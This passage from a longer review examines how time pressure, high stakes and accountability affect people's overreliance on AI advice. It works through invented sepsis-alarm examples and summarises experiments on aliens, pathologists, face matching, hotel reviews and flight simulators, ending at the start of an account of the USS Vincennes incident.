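The following numbers are invented for illustration. The loss and the cost are in the same units, which could be money or harm to patients, including those who wait while she checks.

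| Situation | AI wrong | Check reveals it | Loss | Expected benefit | Cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough time | 0.1 | 0.5 | 100 | 5 | 3 | Check |
| In a hurry | 0.1 | 0.2 | 100 | 2 | 6 | Accept |
| In a hurry, with more to lose | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 20 | 6 | Check |

With enough time, checking prevents an expected loss of 5 and costs 3, so it is worth doing. Haste makes a check less likely to find the mistake, and also more expensive because other patients are waiting. The expected benefit falls to 2 and the cost rises to 6, so the doctor should accept the alarm, even though one alarm in ten is wrong. If a mistake would cost ten times as much, she should check after all. (Later sections compare these predictions with experiments on deadlines and high stakes.)

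Under the rule, checking is worthwhile when there is enough time and the AI is wrong in more than 6% of cases, because 3/(0.5 × 100) = 0.06. When time is short, this threshold rises to 30%, and with the larger loss it falls to 3%.

The rule leaves out the harm that checking can do. Suppose a check with enough time also led the doctor to reject 5% of the AI's right answers, with a loss of 100 each time. That would add an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, which would cancel nearly all of the benefit of 5. Accepting would then be better. Fok and Weld describe this danger, which arises when a right answer comes with a bad reason.

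Biases enter when people misjudge the quantities in the rule. A doctor who has seen three true alarms in a row may conclude that the software is almost never wrong, a bias called insensitivity to sample size. If she thinks it is wrong 5% of the time when the real figure is 10%, she will estimate the benefit of checking at 2.5 instead of 5 and accept an alarm she should have checked. The students in Nourani's experiment who saw the software's strengths first probably made this kind of mistake.

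The illusion of understanding affects the second quantity. If the doctor believes that reading the reasons gives her an even chance of spotting a mistake, when the chance is really one in ten, she will give up 3 to gain 1. Worse, she will think that she has checked. Memorable cases can distort the estimated loss. A doctor who recently treated a healthy man for sepsis may worry too much about false alarms and too little about missed infections.

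She could also estimate everything correctly and still check too little, because she does the work of checking while the patient bears most of the harm from a mistake. This is an incentive problem, not a cognitive bias, and better explanations wouldn't fix it.

### Telling a bias from economy of effort

The best way to reduce overreliance depends on its cause. If people skip checks because checking takes too much time or effort, the remedy is to make it quicker and easier. If they underestimate how often the software is wrong, they need to see its track record. And if they accept advice because it comes with reasons, giving them more reasons could do harm.

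To tell these apart, an experiment would have to fix the quantities in the rule and measure how often people check. Suppose participants can pay 3 cents for a check that catches half of the AI's mistakes, and lose a dollar for each mistake they let through. They should start checking when the AI is wrong more than 6% of the time. Charging money for the check, instead of making it laborious, removes the need to guess how much participants dislike effort. If people who know the error rate start checking at around 6%, they are economising sensibly. If they start only at 15%, they have a bias towards accepting advice. Caution can't explain this, because cautious people would start below 6%. If they start at 6% when told the error rate, but at 15% when they have to estimate it from experience, the bias is in their estimate.

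Another test is to change something that affects none of the four quantities, such as adding a reason that contains no information. People who are only saving effort should check as often as before, so if they check less, the empty reason has persuaded them.

The studies by Vasconcelos et al., Spillner et al. and Bansal et al. did not compare how much people checked with the best possible amount. Their findings are mixed on whether overreliance is a bias. In the mazes, people overrelied about as much with the laborious written path as with no explanation. The mere presence of reasons therefore didn't make them more trusting, which favours the view that people overrely to save effort.

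Bansal's results are harder to explain by the effort that checking takes. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that judging reviews was too easy for explanations to help, and that the arguments about the logic questions were too hard to follow. That would explain why explanations made no difference, but on the beer reviews and the logic questions people accepted *more* wrong answers with them. The reasons may have persuaded people without informing them, which would be a bias. On the beer reviews, people may instead have missed evidence because they were skimming. Some participants said they used the highlights to read faster, and someone who skims a review for the words that support the AI's answer can easily miss the sentence that contradicts it.

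## What time pressure changes

The checking rule in the last section implies that a hurried doctor should accept some alarms that she would check on a quieter night, because she has less time to spare for a check and is less likely to find the mistake when she rushes. So people aren't necessarily biased if they follow more advice under time pressure. Whether they are depends on how good the advice is and how much worse their own judgment gets when they rush.

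### Deadlines, workload and stress

Time pressure means having, or feeling that one has, less time than a task needs. A doctor whose patient has sepsis faces a real deadline, because the patient will get worse as time passes. If the hospital asks staff to answer every alarm within two minutes but does nothing when they take three, the deadline is only a felt one. Workload is how much a person has to do in the time available. Two minutes may be enough for one alarm but not for four. Stress is a person's mental and physical reaction to demands, and a doctor can feel it without any deadline, for instance when a patient's family is shouting at her.

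Most experiments use short time limits, which are easy to set up. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) gave pathology experts a ten-second countdown, but they point out that people in real clinics usually hurry because of the number of cases. The experiments in this section are therefore weak evidence about how people decide under a heavy workload or late in a night shift.

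### The standard argument

The usual case for worrying about haste has four premises:

1. Reading and checking an explanation takes effort.
2. Haste reduces the effort people make.
3. People who make less effort rely on mental shortcuts.
4. When an AI gives advice, the shortcut is to accept it.

If all four hold, hurried people will accept more of the AI's advice, right or wrong, and explanations will do less to stop them.

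The effort needed to read an explanation varies a great deal. In the maze experiments, a highlighted path took far less work to follow than the same path in words, so people on a deadline who can't check a written explanation may still have time to check a visual one.

It is less obvious that haste reduces effort, since people may work harder in the time they have. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) cites a study in which hurried people with an automated aid searched less of each medical X-ray, which looks like less effort. But in a study by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, people planning missile strikes with help from software used it more often when time ran short, but did not significantly change how they solved the problem.

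The classic evidence that people rely more on mental shortcuts when rushed is a 2005 experiment by Jonathan Evans and Jodie Curtis-Holmes on belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. For example, someone might accept this argument because its conclusion is true: all antibiotics are drugs, and some drugs cure infections, so some antibiotics cure infections. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the drugs that cure infections might all be of other kinds. In the experiment, people who had to answer within ten seconds relied more on believability and less on logic than people who could take their time. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) cites later work by Gonthier that supports the same conclusion.

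Belief bias pulls people towards what they already find believable, which isn't always the AI's advice. A hurried doctor who already suspects sepsis may accept an AI's sepsis alarm, but one who attributes the patient's symptoms to physiotherapy may dismiss it. The assumption that people under time pressure default to accepting the AI's advice therefore needs separate evidence.

### Treating aliens against the clock

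In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues asked people recruited online to prescribe medicines to sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of rules for treating them. Some rules depended on an intermediate symptom, such as low blood pressure, which participants had to work out from other rules. The best medicine scored 1, a second-best medicine that addressed fewer symptoms scored 0.5, and anything else scored 0.

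A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, so it would have scored 0.70 by itself. It always explained its choice by naming an intermediate symptom that led to the medicine, which people could check against the rules fairly easily.

Some participants had no AI. Some saw its advice together with the puzzle, and others answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answers. The rest got a random mix of all three. To create time pressure, the screen showed two timers, one for the session and one that allowed a "recommended" 60 seconds per alien. The 60-second timer turned orange, then red, then counted into negative numbers, but nothing else happened. Sessions were equally long with and without timers, so the timers only changed how rushed people felt.

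In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, with timers in every other shift. Among those who saw the advice first, the overreliance rate was 0.51 without timers and 0.56 with them, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.13). But people kept hurrying in the untimed shift that followed a timed one, so the comparison probably understates the timers' effect. A doctor might also keep rushing after a busy spell ends.

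The second experiment avoided this problem by giving each of 316 people a single 20-minute session, either with timers or without.

| | Accuracy, without → with timers | Seconds per alien | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | |
| Advice first | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 0.41 → 0.59 |
| Own answer first | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 0.36 → 0.44 |
| Random mix | 0.73 → 0.73 | 76 → 54 | 0.50 → 0.44 |

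When the advice came first, timers raised overreliance by 18 percentage points (p = 0.008) and nearly halved the time per alien, but accuracy fell by only 3 percentage points. The drop was small partly because the AI failed to recommend the best medicine in only 40% of cases, so the extra overreliance affected about 7 aliens in 100. Some of those cases still earned half a point, because overreliance includes accepting the second-best medicine.

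Scores fell much more for people without the AI, from 0.66 to 0.51. When people working alone had enough time, they were nearly as good as the AI and had little to gain by deferring to it. Under time pressure they were far worse than the AI, so it made sense for them to rely on it more unless they could tell which advice was bad.

The hurried group also got through more work. At 41 seconds per alien, a 20-minute session has room for about 29 aliens, compared with about 16 at 76 seconds. The hurried group did far more good if a wrong medicine merely fails to help. Whether it did more good is less clear if a wrong medicine can kill, because the points lost to mistakes also doubled, from about 4 per session to about 8.

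Time pressure can even improve accuracy. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a 2009 experiment by Rice and Keller in which operators had a highly reliable automated aid. When they had enough time, they tended to ignore its recommendations and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, they followed its recommendations and did as well as the aid alone or better. Time pressure would not have this benefit if the aid were often wrong.

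### Who overrelies

Swaroop and colleagues also divided participants into two equal groups by how often they accepted bad advice. With or without timers, the group that accepted it less often outscored both the AI alone and people without AI. With timers, the other group outscored people without AI but did not outscore the AI alone.

This is partly true by construction, since accepting bad advice lowers a person's score. The researchers therefore also sorted people by their behaviour in the first half of the session and compared their scores in the second half. The pattern held, with one marginal exception, so the tendency seems fairly stable, at least over 20 minutes. Personality questionnaires did not significantly predict who would overrely, so a hospital that wanted to identify these people would have to observe how its staff use advice.

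In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles under time pressure, people who tended to overrely on advice scored 55% when the advice came first and 70% when they had to answer first, though answering first took them longer. The others did about equally well either way and were faster with the advice first. This suggests slowing down only people who tend to overrely, and only on difficult cases. But the analysis used only the random-mix group, which had about 45 people with timers, so the gain from 55% to 70% is based on about 22 people.

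### Pathologists with ten seconds

In 2026, Rosbach and colleagues tested professionals on a task from their own work, estimating the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. The study has the same design as their 2025 study of false confirmation, with 28 experts and a countdown for half of the images. Both papers are probably based on the same experiment, so their agreement shouldn't count as a replication.

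The researchers used a narrow measure of automation bias. Direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so they treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the correct side of 25%. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, experts followed it and switched from one side of that threshold to the other. Switching corrected a mistake 29 times and introduced a new one 38 times. The 38 new mistakes are about 7% of all assisted estimates. They would be a higher percentage of the judgments that had been correct before the experts saw the AI's estimate, because that group is smaller.

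The experts made 19 such mistakes with the countdown and 19 without it, but the mistakes were larger with it. In these cases, their final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. But with 19 cases on each side and widely varying errors, the 8.4-point difference has a standard error of roughly 6, so it could easily be due to chance.

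The evidence that time pressure increased reliance is stronger. The experts' average relative weight on the AI, a measure similar to the weight of advice, rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017). Experts with more years of experience gave the AI less weight.

Whether a weight of 0.54 on the AI was too high depends on how accurate the experts' own hurried estimates were. Working alone, they missed by an average of 13.6 points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. Suppose the AI also typically missed by 13.6 points, and its errors were unrelated to theirs. By the formula in the section on anchoring, the best weight on the AI would then be 0.50 without the countdown and 15.3²/(15.3² + 13.6²), or about 0.56, with it. The experts' actual weight also rose by 0.06, so under these assumptions they increased their reliance on the AI by about the right amount.

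The experts did not distinguish well enough between good and bad advice. They gave less weight to the AI's poorer estimates but still moved towards them. The AI helped overall, though. With its advice, the average error was 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 points under the countdown. Hurried experts with the AI did better than unhurried experts without it.

### Time to move away from the advice

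Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, offer a mathematical model of what an AI's advice does to a judgment. A rational person combines three things: what they believed beforehand, the evidence in the case, and the AI's output. A biased person gives one of them too much weight. For the doctor deciding whether a patient has sepsis, the model is:

odds of sepsis = (evidence from the case)^α × (evidence from the AI)^β × (prior odds)^γ

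All three exponents equal 1 for a rational person. Anchoring on the AI means β is above 1, and confirmation bias means γ is above 1.

Suppose the doctor starts with even odds of sepsis. Given that the patient has just been to physiotherapy, his readings favour "no sepsis" by 3 to 1, while the alarm favours sepsis by 2 to 1. If she is rational, her odds of sepsis are 1 × 1/3 × 2 = 2/3, a probability of 40%. If β is 2, she treats the alarm as favouring sepsis by 4 to 1, so the same evidence gives her odds of 4/3, a probability of 57%, and she thinks sepsis more likely than not.

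The equation has no term for time. Rastogi and colleagues explain its effect using the older account of anchoring, in which people stop adjusting too soon because adjusting takes effort. A short deadline makes them stop even sooner, so people with more time should reject more wrong advice.

Researchers asked 47 online workers to predict whether students would pass a course. An AI showed them its prediction without an explanation. In eight of the 36 test cases, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction, choosing cases where they expected participants to recognize the error. Participants rejected these wrong predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. In the other cases, they disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time, however long they had.

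The result fits the model, but a simpler explanation is that people usually answer better in 25 seconds than in 10, with or without an AI. In these eight cases, a better answer was also one that disagreed with the AI. The experiment had no group working without the AI, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

A second experiment, with 479 people, included such a group. Participants could see three pieces of information that the AI lacked, so that they would sometimes know better. The researchers also tested a way of dividing time between cases. They proved that if extra time helps when the AI's confidence is low and hurts when it is high, the best policy is to give high-confidence cases the minimum time and low-confidence cases the rest. To apply this policy, they gave one group 25 seconds when confidence was low and 10 when it was high. They gave another group the same times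 and also told them whether the AI's confidence was low or high.

| Group | Correct when the AI was wrong and unsure |
|---|---|
| No AI, always 25 seconds | 61.8% |
| AI, always about 18 seconds | 36.4% |
| AI, 10 or 25 seconds at random | 36.2% |
| AI, 25 seconds when it was unsure | 37.5% |
| The same, and told the AI's confidence | 43.8% |

Given the same 25 seconds, people who saw the wrong prediction scored 24 points lower than people who saw no prediction. This is much stronger evidence that the advice influenced people than the first experiment gave, although, as Collins objects, participants had reason to trust an AI that the researchers had described as 85% accurate. Extra time alone barely narrowed the gap. Telling people that the AI's prediction was uncertain helped more, but they still scored 18 points lower. Across all cases, every group scored between 61% and 62%, so none of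 these policies changed the overall score much.

### Whichever answer came first

Time pressure may favour whichever answer came first, because people who run out of time keep the answer they already have. This hypothesis fits belief bias better than the standard argument does. If it is right, time pressure should increase agreement with the AI when its advice comes first and reduce agreement when people answer first.

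*How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) tested people on spatial reasoning and counting tasks. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final decision. The researchers separately varied the time before the first answer and the time for the final decision. Participants with less time for the final decision followed the AI less, as the hypothesis predicts for people who answer first, whereas the standard argument predicts that they would follow it more. The effect of the time before the first answer depended on the task.

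The face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues seems to contradict the hypothesis. Their 129 participants saw two faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and judged whether they belonged to the same person. They then saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system, which they knew to be right 92.3% of the time, and gave a final answer with no time limit. They changed their answer more often after a 2-second look (17.7% of cases) than after a 10-second look (14.8%).

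However, hurried participants also had more reason to switch to the system's answer. The reported averages imply that first answers were right about 63% of the time after 2 seconds and 68% after 10, so hurried participants disagreed with the system more often. When participants disagreed, they switched at nearly the same rate, roughly 45% of the time after the shortest look and 42% after the longest. Confidence mattered much more than time. When the system was right, participants switched to its answer in 30% of the cases where they had been guessing, but in only 7% of those where they had felt sure.

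Hua and colleagues also expected hurried participants to accept more of the system's mistakes. They found no significant increase, but the system made only two mistakes at each viewing time, so they could easily have missed a real increase.

| Study | Which answer came first | What people had to hurry | Effect of haste on following the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues | The AI's | The whole decision | Accepted 59% of bad advice, up from 41% |
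| Rastogi and colleagues, first experiment | The AI's | The whole decision | Accepted 52% of reversed predictions, up from 33% |
| Rosbach and colleagues (2026) | The AI's, on screen with the image | The whole decision | Relative weight of 0.54, up from 0.48 |
| Swaroop and colleagues | The person's | Both steps | Accepted 44% of bad advice, up from 36% (marginal) |
| Hua and colleagues | The person's | Looking at the faces | Changed 17.7% of answers, up from 14.8% |
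| Cao and colleagues | The person's | The final decision | Followed the AI less |

The hypothesis predicts the results well when the AI's answer comes first, but so does the standard argument. When people answer first, the effect of time pressure seems to depend on which step they rush. If they rush their own answer, it is worse and they are less sure of it, so they have more reason to change it. If they rush the final decision, they have less time to be persuaded and tend to keep their first answer. In the experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people had to rush both steps, which may be why the effect was small. This reading fits all six rows, but it comes from comparing different tasks and measures. A proper test would be a single experiment that varies both the order of the answers and which step people rush.

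A doctor who forms her own view at the bedside and has ten seconds left to look at the screen may be more likely to ignore a correct alarm than to accept a false one.

Researchers disagree about what some of the results show. In a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey, people had 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-rays of luggage. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, cite it as evidence that time pressure may increase overreliance, while Rosbach and colleagues cite it as a case of time pressure reducing reliance. Rieger and Manzey's main conclusions are about performance. When an automated aid gave advice before people inspected the X-rays themselves, time pressure worsened performance both with and without the aid. When the advice came afterwards, time pressure worsened performance only for people working without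 the aid. Time pressure never improved overall performance, whereas it did in Rice and Keller's experiment, and people with the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

### Four seconds to decide on an attack

In a study by Salatino and colleagues, 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels played drone operators deciding whether to attack a group of enemies. They had 15 seconds to decide in some blocks of trials and 4 in others, with or without an AI's recommendation. In some scenarios the right choice was clear. In others, an attack endangered civilians or infrastructure, but holding back could endanger allied troops.

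Participants attacked in 96% of the scenarios that clearly justified it, 2% of those that clearly didn't and 60% of the dilemmas. The type of scenario is the only factor the researchers report as affecting these rates. Time pressure and the AI both made participants feel less responsible, though. On a scale from −100 to 100, the average rating was 69.1 with the AI and 75.2 without it, and 70.8 with 4 seconds and 73.3 with 15.

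Salatino and colleagues say the effect of haste supports the view that time pressure may lead to overreliance. But they don't report how often participants followed the AI's advice. Participants may have felt less responsible because they had only four seconds to choose, without relying more on the AI. The differences are also small for a 200-point scale. Still, even a small drop could matter if feeling less responsible makes operators check less carefully in real operations.

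### Ten minutes with a language model

People use language models for work that takes minutes or hours, which adds a different kind of time pressure. Zhi and colleagues gave 393 people seven documents about a town whose water a company had contaminated. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay on whether the town should accept the company's settlement offer. Some could use a chatbot throughout, some only in the first third of the time, some only in the last third, and some not at all. The essay score depended mostly on the number of valid arguments and references to the documents.

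| Access to the chatbot | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People who had the chatbot from the start did best when given 10 minutes and worst when given 30. This reversal is statistically significant overall, but the pairwise differences between the 30-minute groups are not. Extra time helped people who began by working alone much more than people who began with the chatbot. Among people given 30 minutes, those who had the chatbot throughout also remembered less of the documents than those who never had it (2.03 against 2.99 on a seven-point recall score).

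A quick summary can help people in a hurry, but it has a drawback when they have time to think. People who began with the chatbot hardly used the extra 20 minutes to find arguments it hadn't given them, which looks like anchoring on a set of ideas rather than a number. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, a much older model than today's, and the researchers never saw it misrepresent a document in testing. The experiment therefore shows how haste affects the way people use mostly accurate help, but it can't show whether hurried people would have caught errors.

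### Explanations against the clock

The standard argument also predicts that explanations will help less under time pressure. The experiments above can't test this because none of them compared the same advice with and without an explanation under the same deadline. Swaroop et al. and Rosbach et al. always showed explanations with the advice, while Hua et al. showed only the system's verdict.

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, Tatasciore and Loft (2024) gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject automated advice about which uninhabited vehicles to use for missions. They also varied the display's transparency, meaning how much it revealed about the automation and its reasons. Participants judged the advice more accurately with the more transparent display and less accurately when they had less time, but transparency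 did not offset the effect of time pressure.

That could mean either that hurried people skipped the extra information, as the standard argument predicts, or that they read it and gained as much from it as unhurried people did, while haste made the rest of the task harder. Suppose that, with plenty of time, a doctor correctly judges 80 alarms in 100 with explanations and 70 without. If haste lowers both numbers by 15, to 65 and 55, the explanations haven't offset the haste, but they help as much as before, and removing them to save reading time would be a mistake. If haste instead leaves her at 55 with or without explanations, they no longer help her, and the hospital would do better to shorten them or replace them with something she can check in the time she has.

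## What high stakes change

A deadline limits how well the doctor can check an alarm, while the stakes determine how much harm a missed mistake will do. The stakes depend on the size of the loss, whether anyone can undo it, and who bears it. A death is a far larger loss than a needless blood test. A doctor can stop an antibiotic the next morning, but nobody can undo a missile strike on an aircraft. On the ward, the patient bears most of the harm.

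*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) illustrates why reversibility matters with the example of software that wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. If a human decides what happens next, they can look at the video, see that there is no weapon and do nothing. If the software controls a weapon, the mistake may kill someone before anybody notices it.

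The claim that high stakes make biases stronger, so that people make more mistakes, is different from the claim that the same biases have worse consequences when the stakes are high. The second claim doesn't depend on psychology. Suppose the doctor accepts three false alarms in every hundred alarms. If each leads to a 20-euro blood test, her mistakes cost 60 euros per hundred alarms. If each leads to a 5,000-euro operation, they cost 15,000 euros, though she is equally biased in both cases.

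Most of the experiments in earlier sections put only a few dollars at risk, so their error rates may not apply to a real ward if high stakes change the biases themselves. Error rates on the ward could be higher if fear makes people think worse, or lower if people concentrate more when a life depends on the decision.

### A month's income for a right answer

In *Cognitive Biases* (2023), a study that did not involve AI, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested whether very large payments reduce four classic biases. They recruited 1,236 students in Nairobi and offered some a standard bonus of about $1.30 for a correct answer and others about $130, more than the typical participant's monthly income.

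In a task about base rates, students estimated the chance that a woman with a positive screening test has breast cancer. Of women screened at age 40, 1% have breast cancer, and the test is positive for 80% of those with cancer and 9.6% of those without. The correct answer is about 8%, but most people give a much higher figure. Another version gave the same facts as counts, with a diagram. Students also answered two trick questions. One was to find the price of a ball if a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball (the answer is 5, not 10). In the card task, students chose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule, either about numbers and colours or about the legal drinking age.

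| Task | Correct with standard bonus | Change with very large bonus (points) | Extra time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trick questions | 38% | +9.9 | 35% |
| Base rates, as percentages | 11% | −2.7 | 47% |
| Base rates, as counts with a diagram | 25% | +7.5 | 52% |
| Cards, numbers and colours | 19% | −4.8 | 30% |
| Cards, drinking age | 59% | +2.8 | 28% |

Only the improvement on the trick questions was statistically significant. The large bonus didn't reduce anchoring. Raising an obviously random anchor by 60 points raised students' estimates by about 29 points with the standard bonus and 30 with the large one. Across all tasks, students with the large bonus spent 39% longer on each question. Researchers who predicted the results had expected much larger gains in accuracy.

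Enke and colleagues suggest that extra effort helps people override a hasty answer but doesn't give them the right approach to a problem. Trick questions are easy once someone doubts their first answer, whereas a person who doesn't know how to combine a base rate with a test result can still get it wrong after ten minutes. The format of the question seems to have mattered more than the size of the bonus. Giving counts and a diagram instead of percentages raised the share of correct answers from 11% to 25%, while multiplying the bonus by a hundred had no clear effect with either format. A hospital could make the same change to its explanations at little cost.

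The experiment gives no evidence that high stakes strengthen these biases, but it doesn't rule that out. On the cards with numbers and colours, the data are compatible with a fall in correct answers of up to about 13 points. The students also stood only to gain money, and a doctor's fear that a patient will die could affect decisions in ways that the prospect of a bonus doesn't.

### Pressure and explanations together

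Haduong and Smith (2024) added explanations in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*. They asked 302 online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task people do barely better than chance. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI's verdict and then gave a final answer. One group saw only the verdict. A second group also saw the words that had counted for or against it, highlighted using the attribution method LIME. A third read a short justification by ChatGPT, which had been given the label and asked to explain it, and could have argued for the opposite label just as readily.

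Participants judged eight reviews under each of three conditions. In the ordinary condition, a correct answer earned 50 cents. In the payment condition, a wrong answer also cost 80 cents. In the timed condition, a correct answer earned the 50 cents only if given within 30 seconds.

The researchers measured how often people who started with a wrong answer switched when the AI was right, and how often people who started with a right answer kept it when the AI was wrong. Higher is better for both. The table compares each kind of pressure with the ordinary condition for the same group.

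| Explanation | Risk of losing money | 30-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | Accepted right advice about as often; kept right answers less often (down 6%) | Accepted right advice about as often; kept right answers less often |
| Highlighted words | Accepted right advice more often; kept right answers about as often | Both fell |
| ChatGPT's text | Both fell (by 5% and 8%) | Both fell |

The only combination that helped was highlighted words with the risk of losing money. Even then, people accepted correct advice no more often than people who had no explanation and no added pressure. Haduong and Smith don't report the improvement as statistically significant, and it may be due to chance. In each condition, the AI was right about only four of the eight reviews, and people's first answers were wrong about half the time, so the AI had only about two chances to correct each person.

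The evidence of harm is stronger. Among people shown ChatGPT's text, the time limit significantly reduced both measures, and the risk of losing money significantly reduced how often they kept their right answers. This group had done best on both measures in the ordinary condition, so pressure removed an advantage that the text seemed to give. The size of that advantage is unclear, because the paper reports that the text significantly raised accuracy but its table gives identical accuracy figures for all three groups.

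The time limit is better described as making people worse at telling good advice from bad than as making them rely more on the AI. Greater reliance should have led them to accept more of the AI's right advice as well as more of its wrong advice, but with both kinds of explanation, they accepted less of the right advice. Haduong and Smith think the time limit did increase reliance, and one participant admitted to relying more on the AI. People also hurried more than they had to, taking about 20 seconds per review when they had 30.

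The risk of losing money slowed people down instead. They took 40% longer over their first answer and 10% longer over the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. The result in Nairobi was similar. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, however, people relied on the AI less when correct answers paid more. Extra care helps in a maze, where people can check the path, but it helps little with a hotel review, because neither highlighted words nor a fluent paragraph can show who wrote it.

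Higher stakes raise the loss from a mistake, so under the checking rule from the section on overreliance, people put more effort into checking. But higher stakes don't make a check more likely to reveal the mistake. For example, a frightened doctor may read "lactate +15" three times without learning anything more from it.

### Having to answer for the decision

Accountability makes the person who decides bear some of the consequences. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, distinguishes accountability, the obligation to explain and justify a decision to somebody else, from responsibility, the duty to do a task.

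A report for NASA shows what accountability would have to overcome. In one experiment that Skitka, in *Automation*, describes, students flew a simulated aircraft, half of them with an automated aid that told them when to act. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that their gauges were always right. On six occasions the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and on average students obeyed 3.92 times. They can't have been deferring to a better judge, since they knew the gauges were perfect. Nor did they overrate the aid, which they believed gave correct instructions 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. This is automation bias in the strict sense. (They still handled more events correctly overall than students without the aid, about 89 in 100 against 84.)

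In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) used a similar task and held different groups accountable for different things. People accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. Accountability for how fast they responded or how well they kept the aircraft on target did not reduce the bias. A hospital may therefore get more checking if it asks doctors to justify their decisions than if it audits only whether they answered each alarm within two minutes.

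Professional pilots were harder to influence. In *Automation Bias*, a flight-simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, attempts to make pilots feel accountable had no significant effect on their performance, perhaps because pilots already feel so accountable for their passengers that an experimenter can add little. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, and *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports the same pattern in students. Feeling accountable may not have caused the checking, because conscientious pilots may be more likely to do both.

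Weaker or vaguer reminders may do nothing. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring study in which emphasising that users were responsible for the final decision didn't help. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, however, 52 students had to identify friends and enemies in simulated combat. Those whose decision aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but the gap disappeared when students were held accountable.

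Timing may explain some of these differences. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, cites a 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, who found that accountability usually works best when people learn about it before they decide and don't know the views of the person they will answer to. People who know those views can just agree with them. An inquiry after a patient's death can't change how the doctor read the alarm unless she expected to face one. Wilkins also points out that nobody knows how long the effect lasts, since most of the experiments were short.

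### When a doubtful alarm deserves a response

In the hotel experiment, the penalty was the same for calling a genuine review fake as for calling a fake one genuine. This gave people a reason to try harder, but no reason to lean towards either answer. In most dangerous decisions, one mistake is worse than the other. If the doctor treats a man for sepsis he doesn't have, he gets some antibiotics he didn't need, but if he has sepsis and she leaves it untreated, he may die.

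Let *p* be the chance that he has sepsis, *M* the loss if she misses it and *F* the loss from a needless treatment. Assume for simplicity that treatment prevents the whole of *M*. She should treat him when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

If both mistakes are equally bad, she should treat only when sepsis is more likely than not. If missing it is four times as bad, the threshold falls to 20%. The table gives the total loss for 100 similar patients, counting each needless treatment as a loss of 1.

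| Chance of sepsis | Loss from a missed case | Total loss if she treats everyone | Total loss if she treats no one | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 70 | 30 | Treat no one |
| 30% | 4 | 70 | 120 | Treat everyone |
| 4% | 4 | 96 | 16 | Treat no one |
| 4% | 30 | 96 | 120 | Treat everyone |

In the second row, 70 of the 100 alarms are false, but the doctor should act on all of them unless she can tell which ones are false. So an overreliance rate of 100% can reflect good decisions even when most of the alarms are false.

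If a sepsis alarm is meant as a signal to treat, setting it to sound at 20% risk involves a value judgment that a missed case is four times as bad as a needless treatment. Feature weights show how the software reached an estimate of 30% for a patient, but not why 30% is high enough to act on. A doctor who understood every weight could still wrongly take the alarm to mean that the patient probably has sepsis.

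The formula leaves out the option of checking first, which is often best when a quick test is available. Holding back can also be the better choice under the formula, as when an alarm is doubtful and acting on a false one could kill as many people as missing a real threat.

### The *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The captain believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving towards his ship. According to the US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, the captain had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

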